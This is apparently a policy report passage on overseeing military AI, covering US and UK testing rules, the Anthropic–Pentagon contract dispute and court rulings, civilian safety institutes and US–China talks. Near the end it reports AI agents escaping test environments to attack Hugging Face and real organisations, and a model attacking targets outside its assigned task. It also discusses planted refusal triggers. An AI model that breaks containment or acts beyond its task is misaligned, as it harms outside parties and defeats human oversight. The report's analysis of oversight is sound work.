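Section 1533 is the closest thing in American law to a general duty to assess military AI, but its deadlines are slow compared with the technology. If suppliers replace their models every three months, GenAI.mil will have gone through about eight generations of models between its launch in December 2025 and the deadline for assessments in January 2028. An assessment of one version would be of little use in judging the next unless the framework requires quick repeat tests.

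The definition of a major system also has a gap, because it covers only systems that have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A targeting aid with 60 users would not qualify, even if its mistakes could kill people, while an office assistant with 2 million users could. Congress could close this gap by also counting any system that helps select targets, however few people use it.

Section 1533 does not name the operational test office as a member of the team, though the secretary may add it. The named members include the head of research and engineering, who oversees the board that waives requirements, and the services' chief buyers. These officials know the systems well but are under pressure to deliver them. The section does not authorize the team to stop the use of a system that fails its assessment.

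Three other provisions deal with research and testing:

- Section 1534 creates a task force on AI "sandboxes", which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes as isolated computing environments for experiments and training. Testers could use one to see how an agent behaves without connecting it to real weapons or messages.
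- *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224* (2025) concerns AI institutes for national security research and training. Kane and Chaudhry write that Congress directed the department to create one, but the section appears only to authorise it.
- *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* applies to the intelligence agencies. Their chief AI officer must set testing standards for publicly available models that the agencies run on classified systems, and the standards must take account of risk.

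In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed the deadlines for three bodies that Congress had authorised: a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee. They don't cite section numbers, but the first two match sections 1534 and 1533, and the third is probably the steering committee. Their claim deserves some caution, because the same article overstated how little the department had said about its seven AI projects. The steering committee's public report, due on 31 January 2027, should show whether the committee has done its work.

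If the claim is right, reporting to Congress is a limited safeguard. The secretary must brief the committees only after completing each step, so no briefing is due if a team is never formed. Congress could require a report on a fixed date whether or not the department has finished, as it did for the steering committee.

### The act for fiscal 2027

House and Senate negotiators were still working on the next act when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it at the same time as the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the background to the negotiations, a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

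An early draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This would fill a gap. The sources for the story about the false report on a Chinese ship said that similar errors had happened before. A shared record of those errors could have warned other analysts. The same draft contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, so it combines faster deployment with more reporting of failures. A draft section may change or be dropped before the act becomes law.

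### Britain's named officers

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on duties for the people who run its organisations than on special bodies. Under *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), each major part of the ministry, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has suitable checks. When a system moves from its developers to a fighting unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risks.

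The riskier a project is, the more senior the people who must approve it. A team rates the risk by estimating how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. Even a cheap project can go to ministers if its rating is high enough. AI that contributes to the use of force receives special attention, as do novel and contentious uses.

Teams rate the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming the safeguards work as intended. If an analyst checks a detector's marks, the detector could therefore get a lower risk rating and be approved by a less senior person, even if the analyst is too overloaded to catch most mistakes. The same problem arose with the launcher classifier under the American safety standard.

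In Britain, safety duties continue after a system is approved. Teams must monitor the system's performance and its surroundings. When they retrain a model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can damage the old ones. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophe is possible, they must safely halt development or use until they can manage the risk.

Every year the board of each organisation sends the MoD's second most senior civil servant a statement of assurance about its AI, backed by auditable evidence. This gives the board a reason to ask about problems before it signs. But the board is vouching for its own organisation, and the MoD says only that large or risky projects "should" have an independent ethics check. It uses "must" for binding requirements.

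JSP 936 also lets teams depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Some flexibility is sensible because nobody can yet meet every requirement for a neural network. However, this flexibility also means that the evidence behind a signed statement may vary greatly between projects.

The directive sets requirements for British officials but does not show whether they meet them. When the MoD issued it in November 2024, officials were still developing the detailed guidance on assessing risk and on the senior officers' role. The annual statements would be the best evidence of progress, especially if they gave the number of systems each organisation had halted and the number of requirements it had set aside. The MoD expects this process to reassure ministers and, through them, Parliament, but it does not send the statements to Parliament directly.

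### NATO's principles and review board

In 2021, NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability, the principle closest to control, includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

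The principles do not specify how quickly the switch must work or how often testers should try it. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was set to provide some of that detail. The MoD reported in 2024 that the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI and advice on managing risk.

A common standard would help when allies share a system. If a British unit uses an American detector, the unit's senior officer must be satisfied that the detector meets British policy, and shared test records would make that easier than starting again. However, the board cannot order a member's forces to stop using a system, and a certificate would cover only the version and conditions tested.

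### Independence and the power to stop

The arrangements have different strengths:

| Arrangement | Independence from those who want the system | Power to stop it | Staff and money | Reports to the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US operational test office | Strong in law, but the secretary can cut its staff | Indirect, by delaying full production of major weapons | 30 to 45 posts in GAO's table | Yes |
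| US assessment team under section 1533 | Weak, since the AI office leads it | None in the section | None set in the section | Briefings after each main step |
| Memorandum 11 | Weak, since agencies assess their own AI | Left to the agencies | No new money | Not required |
| JSP 936 | Partial, with an independent check recommended for risky projects | Strong, with a duty to halt | Organisations must provide adequate resources | Indirectly, through ministers |

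The American test office can criticise a system but not withdraw it. British organisations must withdraw a dangerous system, but the people who decide usually work for the organisation that wants to use it. Under pressure, the US defence secretary may ignore the test office's report, and a British board may persuade itself that a fault is acceptable.

Governments could combine the two strengths by letting an independent test office suspend the use of an AI system after finding a serious fault. The defence minister could overrule the suspension in writing but would have to tell the legislature. Because the minister could act within hours, the power to overrule would answer much of the objection from supporters of speed that a cautious tester might take a useful system away in the middle of a war. It would also make a named person responsible for accepting the risk, as MIL-STD-882 does for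 conventional weapons.

The office would still need enough people to find the fault. A suspension power would add little to safety if each official had to watch six programmes, had no secure room to work in and relied on suppliers for test results. Staff and money are the features in the table that a minister could most easily remove without changing the law. To keep the office effective, a legislature could set a minimum number of posts by law, instead of only telling the minister to request enough money.

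## How defence works with AI companies, civilian safety institutes and outside assessors

A test office can examine a commercial model only as far as the supplier allows. A defence ministry therefore has to write access into the contract while the supplier still wants the sale. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon always has the data it needs to check and monitor the systems it buys, because many are proprietary. They wrote the report for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American institute that campaigns for civil liberties.

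### What a contract can require

| Term | What the buyer gets | What it does for safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test access | The exact version it will use, with permission to attack it | Testers can measure errors on secret data | The buyer needs testers |
| Information about training | The data sources, the training objective and known faults | Testers know where to look | The supplier may withhold trade secrets |
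| Notice of changes | A warning before the supplier alters the model or its safeguards | Testers know when old evidence stops applying | The supplier may think a change too small to report |
| Right to refuse an update | Continued use of the tested version | The evidence stays valid | The old version may keep a security flaw |
| Limits on use | An agreed list of tasks that are off limits | The model stays out of jobs it cannot do safely | Someone has to notice a breach |

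Test access is the most valuable contract term, because it lets the buyer check the supplier's other claims. Information about training makes the tests better. If the supplier of the vehicle detector admits that its training data included few images of snow, testers can start with snowy conditions.

The two terms about updates work best together. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every 13 weeks, and testers need six weeks to check each one. If the supplier switches every customer over on release day, staff will be using an untested version 46 per cent of the time. A right to refuse the update lets a customer keep the old version until testing is finished. The supplier also has to keep supporting that version and, where it can, send security fixes separately.

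Limits on use can protect the buyer, the supplier or other people. A ministry might forbid its staff to use a general-purpose model for targeting until someone has tested it. A supplier might refuse to sell its model for a purpose it considers dangerous or wrong, as Anthropic did.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the relationship broke down, drawing on emails and statements from both sides.

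By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude. Software in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything.

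In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

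In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

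Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its systems and contracts, usually for fear of spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal determination against Anthropic on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the removal order to 6 March and gives a limit of 180 days, which ended on 2 September. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified work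 off Claude by October. Such a slow withdrawal is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was about to sabotage the model, but it does not prove that the risk was invented, since removing a tool overnight during a war is also dangerous.

Michael gave the Pentagon's case on television in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is the work many of the department's suppliers do. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record. He may have been referring to some that Anthropic had already agreed to drop.

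### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment, but later dropped that argument and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

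On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. They accepted the concern that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the other, required malicious intent.

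Another firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. The majority also cited past refusals. One well-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The case is weak evidence about the version built for defence, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem once it learned of it.

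On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

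The designation that Lin struck down was narrower than Hegseth's first announcement implied. Government lawyers told her court that a contractor could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The software exception is surprising for a supplier that the Pentagon says it cannot trust, even though people can review code before they install it.

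### OpenAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The company accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to enforce these limits by running the models only in the cloud, using its own safeguards and involving security-cleared staff.

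The published clause on weapons bars the model from independently directing an autonomous weapon where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause may add little to existing policy. The technical arrangement matters more because, if OpenAI's description is accurate, it left the company with more practical ability to intervene than Anthropic had, even though the Pentagon had said it feared that Anthropic would interfere as a supplier.

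It can also be hard to tell when a model is "directing" a weapon. Toh and Ayoub mention a successful entry in a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms. In that entry, an OpenAI model would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines. The commander would make the decision, but the model could mistranslate an order and send the drones to the wrong place.

In May 2026, the Pentagon went from one AI supplier to eight on its most secret networks. This made it less dependent on any single company, but it also made a company that insists on a safety limit easier to replace. The starting figure of one may depend on which networks are counted, because Toh and Ayoub wrote in March that Claude and xAI's Grok were both certified for classified systems.

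### Who decides what a model may do

The dispute was about both who decides how a military may use a model and who checks that the model is reliable enough, but these questions need different answers.

The Pentagon has a better claim than an AI company to the final decision on permitted use because its commanders, unlike a company's directors, answer to an elected government. In the middle of an operation, a company might also interpret a vague restriction more broadly than the Pentagon does. Anthropic replied in March that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions covered only broad areas of use. However, someone still has to judge whether a particular operation falls into one of those areas. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but Steptoe reports evidence that the company had said a potential operation would breach its terms.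 Both could be true if the Pentagon had asked about a hypothetical case.

None of this obliges a company to sell. If Anthropic declines to supply a model for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon must do without that model, but it still has the authority to build such weapons with another supplier.

Limiting use to what is "lawful" is also a weaker restriction than it sounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers, and Toh and Ayoub argue that much of the data the military buys this way may concern Americans and should require a warrant. Software that can combine such records for millions of people makes this gap in the law more serious. Anthropic was right to raise the issue, but Congress is better placed to close the gap because a law would bind all eight suppliers, rather than only the one that signed a particular contract.

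### Who checks that it works

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely on grounds of reliability. A developer knows how it trained its model and where the model tends to fail, so its warning deserves weight. But Anthropic could not observe how Claude performed on military networks, and its opinion cannot replace testing in realistic conditions. Permitting "any lawful use" does not make a model reliable either, because a lawful task, such as finding missile launchers, may still be beyond the model's ability.

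Anthropic and the Pentagon could have replaced the ban on autonomous weapons with a testing requirement. Claude could not be used to select and attack targets until an independent tester had shown that its error rate was below an agreed limit under agreed conditions. The Pentagon would decide whether it wanted that use, and the tester would decide whether the model was ready. This approach would not work for mass surveillance, which Anthropic opposes as a violation of rights, however accurate the model is.

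The Pentagon can also partly test its fear that Claude will refuse requests. If testers sent Claude 3,000 realistic, authorised requests and it refused none, its refusal rate for such requests would probably be below 1 in 1,000. A deliberately hidden refusal would be harder to find, as the TrojAI programme showed with planted triggers. If the Pentagon could reject updates, Anthropic could not add a hidden refusal after delivery, but it could still train one in beforehand. The same is true of every other supplier, so replacing Claude with another untested model would change which company the Pentagon has to trust without giving it a new way to check the model.

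### What civilian institutes add

The main civilian tester of AI models in the United States is CAISSI, a centre at the standards agency NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and took its present name in 2026. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS group, which brought in the Department of Defense, the NSA, the Department of Energy and its laboratories, and other agencies. The group tests models for dangers such as helping with nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

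NIST has experts in measurement and a working relationship with the companies, while the defence and energy agencies have people who can recognise a dangerous answer. If a model describes part of a weapon, a scientist with the right clearance can tell whether that part would work, but most civilian testers do not have the knowledge to judge this and should not have it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, also tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. It works with Dstl, the defence laboratory. In one test, which The Next Web reported in September 2026, the institute placed an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In 29 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task by tampering with software they relied on. An older OpenAI model did so in 6 per cent.

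The developer usually sees the detailed findings, government partners see the parts relevant to them, and the public gets a summary. In 2025, the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The arrangement worked because OpenAI chose to act. Neither institute was created with the power to block a release or make a defence ministry stop using a model.

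Their results also cover only part of what a ministry needs to know. The institutes mainly test whether a model could do serious harm, by itself or in the wrong hands, but a ministry also needs to know whether the model does the ministry's own work correctly. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons in every test could still misread a cargo manifest.

### When tests reached real systems

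In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

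For a defence buyer, the most worrying detail is how long the companies took to notice. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the Pentagon's contract had required OpenAI to report such an incident within 48 hours of discovering it, the report could still have arrived nine days after the attack ended. A contract that requires notice therefore also needs to require the supplier to keep logs and monitor its tests as they run.

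The incidents led the White House, the companies and outside evaluators to work together more closely, though mostly voluntarily. In early August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*). Lawmakers criticised the approach as "ad-hoc", while the companies proposed ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. In September Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. At the end of that month six technology companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls and external auditors. The accord is not enforceable in court, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing.

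Outside testing also became harder for a time, because Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities while it improved its security. The pause was sensible, since a badly isolated test can harm people who have no part in it, but it limited what outsiders could learn about those abilities when the need was greatest. Defence institutions could help because they already run closed networks and test ranges. An agent that escapes from its test on such a range should still have no route to the internet, if someone has checked the isolation beforehand.

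### Britain's market for outside assessors

A ministry can also hire a private company to check an AI system. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) studied this market for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. In late 2025 they held 15 interviews, most of them anonymous, with officials and companies. They wanted to help the market grow, so they had reason to favour outside assessors, but they also record officials' doubts.

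British intelligence agencies do most of their AI assessment themselves, because they adopted AI early, when few outside assessors existed. The armed forces have long experience of testing dangerous equipment but lack AI specialists, secure computers and suitable data. Several interviewees called outside help "critical" for defence.

Even so, companies find the market hard to enter. Assessors often cannot see a system's training data or learn how the military will use it. For example, a company cannot judge whether the vehicle detector's test images resemble the real ones if it does not know where the army will fly the detector. JSP 936 is too general to define a passing score. Britain also has no certification scheme for assessors, so a good one cannot easily prove that it is better than a bad one. Officials who cannot tell good assessors from bad ones often adapt their own procedures instead.

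Money is another obstacle. Contracts are often short, and a small company may not survive if a pilot project leads to no further work. Much of the funding for autonomy in British defence will not arrive until 2027. Some officials also place little value on assurance. One said that colleagues see it as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

Security clearance requirements further limit who can assess defence systems. Work on secret systems may require cleared staff or "List X" status, which the British government gives to contractors whose sites may hold classified material. In the United States, Anthropic waited 18 months for its top-secret clearance, and a small assessor with a six-month contract could not wait that long. Police officials told Karner and colleagues that they tend to return to the same few vetted companies because they cannot describe their needs to the whole market.

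Relying on a few cleared companies is convenient but can weaken the independence of assessments. The defence company QinetiQ already runs tests at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. A company that earns much of its income from one ministry may hesitate to fail a system the ministry badly wants, even if nobody asks it to be lenient. Secrecy makes such leniency harder to detect. Cleared assessors usually cannot publish their findings, so Parliament has to rely on the ministry's own summary.

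One official suggested that the government should set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers or their assessors should produce the evidence, and the government should then validate the system, either directly or through another company. This would keep the most secret data in government hands. But the government would need enough specialists to set good thresholds, and a shortage of specialists is the main reason it needs outsiders.

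The ministry could divide the testing to make better use of the few people with clearance. Uncleared companies would test the detector on public or artificial images and publish their methods, and a small cleared team would repeat the tests on secret images. If the detector finds 92 per cent of vehicles in the public or artificial images and 90 per cent in the secret ones, the public results are a reasonable guide for conditions like those in the secret set. If it finds only 70 per cent in the secret images, the ministry knows not to rely on the public results, and can tell Parliament so without revealing the images.

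## What rival militaries can do together on AI safety

A defence ministry has much less reason to report an AI system's failed test to a rival than to its own parliament. But Chinese and American ships and aircraft often operate close together, so faulty software on one side can kill people on the other. In spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

If an accident harmed both sides equally, as in the race model, each would have a strong interest in the other's precautions. But most military accidents harm one side more, so a government has to judge how much it benefits from a rival's safety.

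Suppose country B's ships use air-defence software that has a 2 per cent chance each year of sinking one of country A's ships, with 300 sailors aboard. Country A knows a method that would halve this chance, saving an average of three of its sailors a year. But the method would also make B's missiles more accurate in a war. If the chance of war is 1 per cent a year and the better missiles would kill 500 more of A's sailors, sharing the method would cause an average of five extra deaths a year, and A should keep it secret. If A can share only the part that prevents mistaken firing, and this would cause only 100 extra deaths in a war, the average falls to one a year and A gains by sharing.

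The sum leaves out a further danger, which is that B might use its ships more boldly once it trusts their software.

### Why test results stay secret

A test report lists the conditions in which a system fails. If a vehicle detector misses half the vehicles among trees, an enemy who reads the report will park its vehicles there. A list of attacks that work is even more sensitive.

A government could publish only its good test results, but a rival would have no reason to believe them. To check them, the rival would need the detector's model and test images, and it could use the model to design paint patterns that deceive the detector. Arms inspectors can count missile silos in satellite pictures, but pictures do not show whether a drone's software waits for an operator's approval, and engineers can change that setting overnight.

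Testing methods are much easier to share. An enemy would learn nothing about a particular weapon from the formula for how many trials without a failure are needed to support a reliability claim, or from the advice to split drone video into training and test sets by flight instead of at random.

### How the United States shared nuclear safety

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the coded switches that keep a nuclear weapon from arming. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. He shared the idea and the reasons for it, but the government kept the designs secret because they could have revealed how American weapons armed and how to bypass the lock.

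After the Cold War, the United States went further with Russia and supplied equipment for storing and moving warheads securely. It was more cautious with Pakistan after 2001, paying for training and physical security but withholding its own locks, which might have exposed American designs. Pakistani officials feared that American devices would contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

China received less. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that cooperation on nuclear science, power and civil safety followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the 1990s but ended late in the decade, amid American accusations of spying. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has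 since derailed official work on nuclear security too (NTI, 2026). Experts still met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that how a government can share a safety technology depends on how complex it is. A simple idea can be passed on with little contact, but engineers have to explain a complex technology in person, which risks revealing other secrets. Sharing complex technology therefore usually requires technical communities that already know and trust each other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson about contact between experts, but warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also advance China's capabilities. It describes risk-management procedures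 and incident reporting as safer subjects than technical cooperation.

Some AI safety ideas are as simple as the idea of a coded lock. An official could explain in a speech why releasing a weapon should require a switch that the model cannot operate, and a rival could then build its own. Other safety methods, such as training a drone to ignore decoys, also make a weapon more effective.

Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch applies even more to AI. China would be unwise to install an American safety model on its ships, because TrojAI's best detectors could not reliably rule out planted triggers. Published methods and open code avoid much of this problem, since each side can inspect them and write its own version. Chinese and American civilian AI researchers already read each other's papers, but the two countries' weapons testers have far fewer exchanges of this kind.

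### What Chinese military writers fear

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied what Chinese officers and defence engineers write for each other. His *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles published between 2016 and 2022. The writers complained of poor military data, vulnerable networks and immature testing. They worried that an enemy could deceive AI systems, that commanders could not understand or trust the results, and that a mistake could escalate a conflict.

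Such worries matter particularly in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party and emphasises central command. Software that acts outside its orders threatens the Party's control as well as the mission, so Chinese commanders have a reason to be cautious that does not depend on sharing American values.

The articles are still limited evidence. An engineer who describes a weakness may be asking for money to fix it, and the articles predate the current generation of models. Worry about AI also doesn't necessarily slow its adoption. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also reports his warning that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless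 someone clearly defines which decisions people should make.

Public evidence about what the PLA has adopted comes mainly from procurement notices, company announcements and state media. In later studies of thousands of notices from 2023 and 2024, CSET found that the PLA was seeking AI for intelligence, targeting and decision support, and that its suppliers included many civilian companies. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters later reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the assessments.

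In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a trial in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. With 200 drones, the soldier could give each an average of 18 seconds of attention an hour, so software must have done most of the controlling. The broadcast does not replace a test report, and China publishes no equivalent of the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI. No error rates for its military systems are public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the PLA tests its AI carefully in secret.

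### What states have already agreed

The existing agreements either include many countries and require little that anyone can check, or include the main rivals and say very little:

| Agreement | Who accepted it | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, rigorous testing, training about automation bias, and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves |
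| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | A general call for responsible use |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | 61 states, including the United States but not China | A "blueprint" that covers human control, testing and risk assessment |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending, without the United States or China | Twenty principles, including human responsibility and clear chains of command |
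| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against | International law applies to military AI at every stage of its life |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | People must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |

None of these is a treaty, and none provides for inspections. The Political Declaration is the most useful to a tester because it names specific practices. A state that endorses it promises to test systems throughout their life cycle, and other states can ask to see the policy it uses to carry out that promise. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause before the final version.

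The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of REAIM's Global Commission, advised governments to build responsibility into a system from the earliest design decisions. The advice is not binding. Support for the summits' own documents fell in 2026, when the two countries with the most advanced military AI both withheld their endorsement.

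The UN resolution also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, which he published in 2025. Another resolution late that year arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. Such talks can help smaller states shape the rules, but they cannot bind anyone.

The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions is narrow enough to be meaningful, but it leaves a large gap. A president could personally decide whether to launch while relying on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. If the warning is false, human control of the decision may not help.

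States can also agree on a rule while defining its terms differently. China has told UN talks on autonomous weapons that it considers a weapon unacceptable if it has several features, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it starts. A weapon with an off switch would not fit that description, even if its operator had no time to use the switch.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. On 21 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade negotiations. Four days later the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

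*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the arrangement, which differ slightly. The American government calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promises the next exchange "by November". The Chinese government calls it AI and promises the exchange "in November". Unless both governments mean the same systems, the difference in names could matter a great deal, because one side could later argue that an ordinary targeting program is not "super intelligence" and does not need reporting.

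Trump had limited expectations from the start, saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more ambitious. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the round of talks due that month took place.

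Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control and preventing security risks. VOA notes that no written statement contains the military agreement. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", but did not explain which actions are major. For now, each government can interpret the agreement to allow whatever it already does.

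On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin adopted a declaration committing their countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of the passages quoted in Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace'* concerns AI, but the dialogue would be a natural place to discuss AI in missile warning.

The US and China kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

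### An incident channel

The channel still lacks most of the details it needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

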